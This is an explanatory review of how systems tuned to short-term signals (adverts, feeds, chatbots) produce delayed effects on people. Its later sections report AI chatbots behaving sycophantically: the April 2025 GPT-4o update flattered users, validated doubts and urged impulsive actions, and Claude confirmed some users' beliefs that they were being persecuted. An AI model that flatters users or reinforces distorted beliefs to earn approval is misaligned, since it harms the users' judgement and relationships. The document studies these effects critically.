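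The evidence from forecasting that models share errors is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the shared outcomes alone would make the errors correlate. If half the questions resolved as "yes", two people guessing independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would have errors that correlated at 0.8. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, but cautious forecasts near 50 per cent would also be too high on average if most questions resolved as "no".

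Models also write alike, but researchers disagree about how much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and describes the results as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, alongside many rarer images. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

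Their main objection is to how the original study measured similarity. It treated two answers as alike when their numerical similarity score exceeded 0.8, but between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and a form. Pairs in the original study exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so shared subject and form don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, but Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who did and found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

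These results don't measure ρ for late effects, because they record shared wrong answers on tests rather than lasting changes in people. But a correlation of only 0.01 multiplied the spread by ten, and models that so often agree on wrong answers probably give their users some of the same wrong advice. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which twenty firms each interview the top quarter of the applicants. About 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview if the firms ranked them at random, but around 20 per cent got none when each firm used a randomly chosen language model. Some of that exclusion may be justified, because accurate models should agree about unsuitable applicants.

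Scientific vocabulary provides a rare measurement of unsteered effects adding up. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that words associated with language models had become much more common across scholarly databases, often by more than 3,000 per cent in science and engineering. The study can't show how individual authors used chatbots, but thousands of separate decisions about wording moved the literature in one direction, and probably no one trained a chatbot to change how scientists write.

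### Models that change the data they learn from

In the arithmetic above, μ and k were fixed. But a model that changes people also changes the data developers use to train its successor. Researchers call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn s minutes of watching, and every predicted minute adds b minutes. If the platform repeatedly retrains its model on the latest watch times, the prediction settles at s/(1 − b). This has the same form as μ/k, with 1 − b as the restoring force. When s is 1, the prediction settles at 2 minutes if b is 0.5 and at 20 minutes if b is 0.95. If b is 1, the prediction never settles.

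Hardt optimistically concludes that a penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge, however strong the feedback, as long as some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Hardt also concludes that the predictions stay proportional to quality, but this requires the same feedback for every video. Without a penalty, a video worth 1 minute with feedback b = 0.5 settles at 2 minutes, while one worth 0.8 minutes with b = 0.8 settles at 4, so the worse video ranks first.

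Retraining can also settle on the worst possible model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this with an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In one instance of it, a model has a single adjustable number θ between −1 and 1, and people respond to the model so that the data take the value z = 0.75θ. The developer wants to minimize a loss of −θz + θ²/2. At each retraining, the developer treats the latest z as fixed and minimizes the loss by setting θ equal to z. If θ starts at 1, it falls to 0.75, then to 0.56, and eventually toward zero, which is the worst possible value.

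Each update lowers the loss on the current data, but people then respond and the data shift. The loss after their response is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 at the start to zero, its maximum. The process stops at θ = 0 because that is the best choice for the data it produces. A developer who retrains this way resembles the horizon-one system that reduces trust, since both optimize for current conditions and ignore how their choices change those conditions.

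This happens only when people respond strongly enough. If z were less than half of θ, the same updates would end at the best model. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the framework, proves more generally that under suitable conditions on the loss, the models that retraining settles on are close to the best ones. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining converges without any assumption about how people respond if the developer chooses at random among the successive models. But Miller and colleagues' example shows that retraining can converge to a bad result.

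Anticipating people's response also does not always reduce a model's influence. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) compares a developer who ignores the response with one who allows for it. Suppose a drug would help 70 per cent of patients, and confident predictions raise that share through the placebo effect. With a moderate effect (0.3 in the paper's formula), the first developer predicts 70 per cent and is right. The second predicts 85 per cent, which raises the true share to 74.5 per cent. That prediction is wrong on average, but it lowers the total error because outcomes become less uncertain. When people instead react against predictions, as drivers do when they crowd onto a recommended road, the developer who anticipates the reaction shifts the outcome less.

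In some systems, the restoring force is negative, so deviations grow by themselves. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulated a classifier with two groups of users. Both groups began with 1,000 people and similar accuracy, and users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate. Chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one had almost disappeared from the data. In a simpler example, a system gives everybody the same number, half the users want 1 and half want −1, and users are more likely to leave the larger their squared error. Giving everyone 0 treats both groups equally, but any small imbalance grows by about 10 per cent per round, even if nobody intends to favour either group.

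Competition can improve this outcome. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models users who divide their time among several services, each of which retrains on the users it attracts. In the stable outcomes, each group uses a single service, and adding services makes predictions more accurate. This works because users notice the errors and can leave. Competition would do much less about a change that users notice only years later or never.

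A loop between models and people can also cross a one-way threshold. In the formal model of Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, one language model learns from its users' beliefs and broadcasts a summary, which the users treat as independent evidence. Everyone therefore counts the same evidence twice, then again in the next round. For N participants, including the model, the result depends on

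(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight the model gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's. When this product was 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth in simulations. At 1.1, every run locked in a false belief, because confidence multiplied with each round while fresh evidence only added to it. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

The model leaves out several factors that would work against such a belief. Its users never talk to each other, and neither they nor the AI discount what they have already heard. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that language models acquire independently of people as opposing forces, but leave open how strong these are. They also report sustained drops in the diversity of real users' messages after releases of new GPT versions, but diversity rose in some cases, and a new release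 may attract different users.

### What is known about restoring forces

Scientific vocabulary shows a restoring force, at least on conspicuous words. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became less frequent soon after researchers identified them in March and April 2024 as typical of ChatGPT. "Significant", a common word that attracted less attention, kept rising, and "is" and "are" kept declining. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors began to avoid words associated with ChatGPT. Other researchers attributed the drop in those words to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that it began too early for that. If they are right, k was high for changes that people could recognize and close to zero for the rest.

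Even within the same group of people, one effect may fade while another persists. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 31 of 61 students access to ChatGPT for five days of creative tasks. These students' ideas improved, but the advantage had largely gone by the seventh day, when they worked without ChatGPT. Their ideas also became more alike, and remained so thirty days after the experiment. The two groups had started with similar scores for how alike their ideas were, but by then the average was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 in the control group. The study is small, and the final comparison used a single task about uses for a sponge.

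Forecasting sites may be unusually good at pulling people's beliefs back towards the truth, because every question eventually gets an answer. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After accounting for the forecasters' movement towards the truth, he found no significant movement towards the language models' predictions. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it can't rule out an influence. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

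AI systems may make their own mistakes less likely to be corrected. Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's answers, and Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges, and all gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. If models' mistakes grow more alike, the errors will cancel less (raising ρ) and judges will catch fewer of them (lowering k).

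None of these studies estimates k for political beliefs, professional skills or habits of reliance, or for the corrections that courts, competitors and elections might make. Experiments that reverse a change to a social media feed come closest, since they show how much of an effect remains afterward. Without such estimates, even a precise measurement of an AI system's daily effect on its users is not enough to predict the long-run result, because the total effect of a daily push of 0.01 can level off at 0.2 or at 10, depending on k.

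## What have recommenders and adverts tuned to short-term signals done over time?

Adverts and recommenders have the longest record of any systems tuned to short-term signals, and companies have tracked some of their effects for years. They usually do this with A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to two versions of a service and compare the groups' behaviour. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded about such tests at a workshop. A platform with more than ten million monthly users runs at least 10,000 A/B tests a year, and a typical test lasts between three days and three months. Companies care most about results over a quarter or a year, but they choose between versions using the early figures. They can therefore adopt a change that gains clicks in its first two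 weeks but loses visitors in its tenth month.

A few experiments ran long enough to follow such changes. We judge each by whether the late effect was outside what the company was tuning for, and whether it was large, lasting and consistent in direction.

### Learning to ignore adverts

People who see many poor adverts on a search page gradually stop paying attention to them, which advertisers call ad blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured it.

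Showing users more adverts immediately gives them more to click on, and it gradually changes their habits. The gradual effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, which also varies with the season and with other updates to the site. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for that variation with statistical models, so they changed the experiment instead.

In their design, one group sees the new adverts for months while a control group sees the usual ones. Both groups then see identical adverts. Any difference that remains between the groups in this "post-period" must come from what they saw earlier.

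A post-period produces no result until the treatment ends, so the team added a second comparison. Each day, it picked a fresh group of users who otherwise saw the usual adverts and showed them the new ones for that day only. Strictly, it picked browser cookies, since Google could not always recognize a person. The fresh group and the long-exposed group got the same treatment on the same day and differed only in which adverts they had seen before.

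Suppose extra adverts bring 120 clicks per thousand searches on the first day. Three months later, in December, when people shop more, the group that has seen them throughout makes 114 clicks, while a group seeing them for the first time makes 126. The change in habits has therefore reduced clicks by 12, but a simple before-and-after comparison would show a drop of only 6. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) calls this the first experimental design proposed specifically for inferring long-term results by comparing cohorts.

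Google followed ten changes to its advertising system this way. In each case, users' willingness to click drifted along a roughly exponential curve and levelled off at a new value, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. A constant push against a restoring force produces the same kind of curve, where the shared rate corresponds to a single value of k and the different resting levels correspond to different values of μ.

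Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, traced the shift in users' clicking habits to the quality of the adverts they had already seen or clicked on, including the pages behind them. Users became more inclined to click after good adverts and less inclined after poor ones, so the team could predict the long-run effect of many changes from measurements available within days.

Google acted on these findings. In 2011 it changed the auction that ranks adverts to account for the long-term impact of showing each one. It later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited users and the business.

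Ad blindness was a late effect: it reduced clicks, which Google already counted, but too slowly for a short test to detect. It also persisted after the treatment ended, which is why it could be measured in the post-periods. Google had a financial reason to look for ad blindness and then adjust its adverts to account for it. It would not have had that reason to look for a change in users that didn't reduce clicks.

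### Twenty-one months of radio adverts

Listeners to the music service Pandora took much longer to respond. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million of them between June 2014 and April 2016. Different groups got three, four or six commercial breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 adverts per break. Each listener stayed in the same group throughout. Pandora could not fill every slot, and the experiment covered only its mobile app, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 adverts an hour.

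By the final month, each extra advert per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1 per cent. The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A test lasting a month or two could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three. Most of the lost hours came from people who listened on fewer days or had stopped altogether. On the days people did listen, they listened for nearly as long as before.

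*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users. The effect on listening also took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on paid subscriptions stabilized in under six months. A test long enough to measure one effect of a change may therefore be too short to measure another.

Pandora's adverts ran on timers, so these experiments measure how people respond to a fixed policy, not what a learning system would choose. Any system that set the number of adverts from a month of data would have left out about two thirds of the effect on listening. Listening hours fell almost linearly as adverts increased.

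It was still small compared with the immediate gain. One extra advert an hour was an increase of 28 per cent on the usual number. With listening down by 2 per cent, Pandora would still have played about 25 per cent more adverts in total. Unlike in the example of exaggerated headlines, a system that counted adverts over two years might well make the same choice as one that counted them over a month. (By agreement with Pandora, the researchers did not discuss what the company should do.)

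Goli and colleagues also tried the statistical methods that a company without an experiment would have to use. The resulting estimates were often biased and sometimes in the wrong direction. For example, some estimates implied that more adverts would reduce paid subscriptions, whereas the experiment showed an increase. A developer who trained a recommender on late effects estimated from ordinary logs would face the same problem.

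### How often early results mislead

The experts at the workshop agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 per cent of the time. Researchers at Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

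Effects change in size more often than in direction. In an experiment at Pinterest, badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent later. Novelty often explains such a decline. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test in which one group of users could click through to the Mail app and the other to Outlook.com. The difference in clicks between the groups shrank rapidly from day to day.

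Novelty can also take weeks to wear off. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a test that added a panel of trending topics to the search page of the Chinese app WeChat. The panel's effect fluctuated without a clear trend for seven weeks, then declined steadily. A company that stopped the test after six weeks, which is longer than most tests run, would have missed the decline.

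Some effects do change sign, and Sigerson and colleagues collected several cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking, including one against clickbait | Activity rose on most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
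| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

These cases all concern quality or relevance, and in each one an early count of activity would have favoured the worse service. At Bing, for example, users who have to search again generate more searches. Errors from short-term tuning in this area therefore tend to go in the same direction, so they accumulate.

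It is hard to know how common such cases are, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. The workshop's participants thought that published work exaggerates them because a reversal makes a more interesting paper. But platforms usually end tests with very large effects early and reserve long tests for unusually important changes, so year-long tests are a poor sample of the rest. The Netflix comparison also stopped at two months, and most of the effect at Pandora appeared later than that.

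The tests also mainly measure what the companies want to know, such as visits, viewing time and revenue. Researchers have to survey users to find out whether a feed changes their beliefs.

### Feeds and political attitudes

Most large experiments on feeds have found no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them less active on the platforms. But it had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect, even though users saw a lot of content from like-minded sources. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube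 found little evidence that their algorithms trap people in "filter bubbles" of similar views.

These null results count against the idea that feeds keep pushing attitudes in one direction. If they did, the attitudes of people who kept the algorithm and people who gave it up would differ more with each week of the experiment. Researchers found no such difference, so any continuing push was too small for them to detect over that period.

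The experiments can't measure how a feed affected its users before the experiments began. If the feed changed a woman's opinions in her first months on the platform and the change lasted, she would give the same answers whether or not researchers later switched the algorithm off. To detect such an effect, researchers also need people who have not been using the algorithm.

Gauthier and colleagues studied users of X, who could choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. In the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, the researchers paid US users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so some people switched to the algorithmic feed, others switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they had. A total of 4,965 participants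 completed the final survey.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
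| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on in this table are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the effects of switching off are. On a combined index of views about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility towards the other party.

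Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because about three times as many people took part in the comparison for switching off as in the one for switching on. For the Trump question, the reported p-value implies a 95 per cent range from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 1.6. That range excludes a fall of 5.5 points, which would have cancelled the effect of switching on, but includes a fall of two or three points. The effect of switching on is also uncertain, with a range from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

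Gauthier and colleagues attribute the persistence partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media, and users who saw its selections began to follow conservative activists. Nothing prompted these users to unfollow the activists after the algorithm was switched off, so they kept following them and the chronological feed continued to show their posts.

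Differences between users could also explain the asymmetry. People who used the chronological feed before the experiment had turned down the default, and they may respond to the algorithm differently from everyone else. The researchers compared two different groups of users over the same seven weeks, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for one group.

The results suggest that the algorithm has most of its effect early. If it had continued to move established users by 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, those who kept it would have diverged from those who left it, and they did not. But this inference is weaker because the algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, and the accounts that users followed may have kept both groups moving together.

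*Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, suggests that opinions about current issues can shift in weeks, while political identities may take much longer. The study found no effect on partisanship after seven weeks, which is equally consistent with a slower effect and with no effect at any length.

It is also unclear whether the political shift was unintended. The algorithm made people more active on X, so the shift could be a by-product of choosing engaging posts. It could also reflect what the platform's owner wanted users to see. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not examine the algorithm's inner workings. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners. That makes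 a by-product more plausible, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm used in 2023.

Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent study that used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down in X's feed. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, whereas neither of the algorithm switches in Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment did. One possible explanation is that the extension changed only people's exposure to hostile posts, while switching algorithms changes many things at once, and their effects may offset each other. If so, ranking such posts higher because they attract replies would have an effect that a test of the whole feed might not detect.

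### When a whole population changes together

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society, so they can't detect changes that reach both groups. Suppose a feed directly moves each user's opinion by d, and people also adopt a share s of the average shift around them. If everyone uses the feed, the average shift x satisfies

x = d + sx, so x = d/(1 − s)

With d = 0.1, the population moves by 0.2 if s = 0.5 and by 1 if s = 0.9. In both cases, an experiment that takes the feed away from a few people measures a difference of only 0.1, because those people still hear from everyone else. If people react against the views around them, s is negative, and the population moves by less than the measured difference.

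The null results remain informative in this model. If d is zero, conversation has no effect to multiply, so the population does not shift however large s is. An effect too small to detect could produce a large shift only if s were close to 1.

Feeds can also affect people by changing what others write. A politician who notices that angry posts reach more people may write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will see them too. This effect does not pass through d, and comparing the two feeds would miss it even if it were large. *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022) lists such strategic behaviour and the feedback between recommendations and preferences among the main obstacles to understanding recommenders. Outside researchers also rarely have access to the platforms' data, and a test that might reduce engagement can cost a company revenue.

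Advertising has the same problem. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on users don't capture how a change affects advertisers or how advertisers react. In *Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising*, Yu (2026) points out that a new auction rule changes how advertisers with limited budgets bid. It also changes the number of users, because people stay longer when they can tolerate the adverts. Yu proposes splitting the advertisers' budgets between the versions under test so that the experiment measures some of these reactions.

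Even a test that runs for years can miss effects that spread from one user to another. Facebook keeps a holdout group of users who see none of the changes it is testing, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* uses that group as a nine-year experiment on adverts. Such a group can reveal effects that take years to develop in individuals, but its members still have friends on the ordinary version and still read posts by people who write for that version's algorithm.

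Researchers could instead vary the feed for whole cities or countries, so that people who influence each other get the same version. But this leaves fewer units to compare, which makes small effects harder to detect. Goli and colleagues describe this problem in the days of broadcast advertising, when companies could compare regions but had too few of them. An experiment on fifty cities has only fifty units, however many people live in them, so it could miss the changes of a fraction of a per cent that an experiment on 35 million individuals can detect.

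## What do chatbots and coding assistants leave behind after the task is done?

Chatbots and coding assistants have been studied for less time than adverts and feeds, and most research on their after-effects dates from 2025 and 2026. A conversation with a chatbot can change how someone judges a quarrel or how much they rely on the chatbot next time. A coding task leaves behind the code and whatever the programmer learned or failed to learn while producing it.

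### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

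OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can have this result. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

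Training steered the chatbot toward flattery because agreeable replies earned approval, but it did not steer what users did afterwards. If someone resigned from her job after an encouraging conversation, her thumbs-up recorded that she liked the encouragement, but the training signal included nothing about the months that followed.

OpenAI's checks before the launch covered much the same short period. A/B tests showed that users liked the new version, and none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. The company corrected it within days because anyone could see the flattery in the replies. A weekend of monitoring would not have revealed a gradual change in users' beliefs, and neither of OpenAI's accounts of the episode reports what users went on to believe or do.

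For each case, we can ask whether a tool trained on long-run outcomes would have had the same effect. GPT-4o probably would not have become so flattering, since the restored version was the same product with different training and gave more balanced replies. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The restored version had also learned partly from short-term feedback, and no version learned from what happened to users months later, so we can only compare more weight on approval with less.

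### Flattering advice

Experiments can show how flattery affects people by assigning it at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a chatbot.

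| Experiment | Participants | Felt more in the right | Less willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare the group that got sycophantic replies with the group that did not. In the live conversations, the differences were about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to apologize or make amends. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these results.

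In a preprint with the same title, which reported two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would push the model towards the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

Chatbots may change users' beliefs partly because training rewards it. People rate a reply about a quarrel after it has influenced their view of the quarrel, so training can select for replies that change their minds, much as a recommender can gain clicks by changing users' opinions. If the reply leads someone not to apologize the following week, that has no effect on the rating.

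The experiments measured intentions immediately after a single exchange. They can't show whether users' feeling of being in the right lasted until the next day, or through a conversation with the other person, who would presumably disagree. That disagreement may move users back toward their earlier view, unless they have stopped talking to the other person.

The live experiment gives fairly clear evidence that sycophancy contributed to these effects. Both groups took the same kind of problem to a chatbot, but only the sycophantic version had these effects, so asking a machine for advice cannot be the whole cause. It is harder to show that short-term training makes commercial models flatter people. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, and the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment affirmed people about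 as often as leading products. But the human answers came from newspaper columnists and the most popular replies on a forum, and a user's own friends might also have taken her side.

### A month of daily conversations

In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

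On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The link with dependence was the strongest.

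However, participants chose for themselves whether to continue past five minutes, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot for longer. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day and the mean was a little over five, so the study also provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot. Participants' initial loneliness predicted their final loneliness far better than their time with ChatGPT did.

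The effects of the voices look favourable but are hard to interpret. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But people used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. The engaging voice may have reduced dependence for a given amount of use while also increasing use, which was associated with more dependence. Comparing people who spent equal time misses any dependence that came from longer use.

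We can't settle the attribution question from this trial because all the groups used GPT-4o, and the voice groups differed only in the voice and its instructions. A chatbot trained on how lonely people were a month later might have ended conversations sooner or suggested ringing a friend. It might also have talked longer with some isolated people, if they did better with more conversation. The researchers measured dependence while people were still doing the daily sessions, so we also don't know how much of it would have faded once they stopped.

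### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. They rarely knew what a user valued, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. Other Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

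About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. In one recurring pattern, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof. Other users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and sent them. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

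The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

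Data on single conversations cannot show how the effects add up in one person. If severe distortion occurred at random, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24 per cent chance of encountering it within a year. If the same few vulnerable people have most of these conversations, far fewer people would encounter it, but it would happen to them repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances compound, because false beliefs lead people into situations that reflect those beliefs. That is plausible, but their data don't follow individuals across conversations.

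In more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise took several months, and users also disclosed more distress over time. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so that troubled conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

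User ratings matter because training might select for the kinds of conversations that users rate highly. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was well below average when users showed signs of regretting an action, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users can therefore express regret in their ratings if they feel it soon enough, but a user who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain.

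Anthropic does not train Claude on users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and supplies a reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose the best reply from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering replies among its choices did not change much as the samples grew.

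In the earlier calculation's terms, the covariance between the reward and this kind of harm was close to zero on these prompts, so training on the preference model's scores would do little to make replies more or less disempowering. The researchers also simulated a scorer that always picked a reply without disempowerment when one was available, which shows how much selection among the same replies could have reduced the harm. The prompts were artificial, and a preference model is only one part of training, but this is unusually direct evidence that a reward can be almost unrelated to an effect.

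Most of the users in these conversations actively asked for validation, verdicts or scripts, so a tool trained on long-run outcomes would get the same requests. Whether it would answer them differently depends on which outcomes its developers measured, because most people who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them and might have reported a year later that they were satisfied.

### Why delayed outcomes are hard to credit

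*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty as a credit-assignment problem, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. A user's well-being next month depends on many replies and on everything else in her life, and developers rarely observe it. Training therefore uses plentiful, quick signals, such as whether someone prefers one reply to another.

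Suppose a single flattering reply lowers someone's well-being a month later by a hundredth of a standard deviation compared with a frank one. Researchers would need tens of thousands of people to detect this, as with the small changes in trust in newspapers. The live quarrel experiment had 800 people, which was enough to show that users prefer flattery in the moment but too few to detect an effect this small.

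If a chatbot gives one such reply a day and the effects add up, the difference after thirty days is 0.3 standard deviations, which an experiment could detect with two groups of about 90 people. The experiment could show that a month of flattery is harmful long before anyone could tell which replies did the harm. That is enough for researchers who compare whole policies, but reinforcement learning that scores each reply by the final result needs to know which replies did the harm, or needs a great many users.

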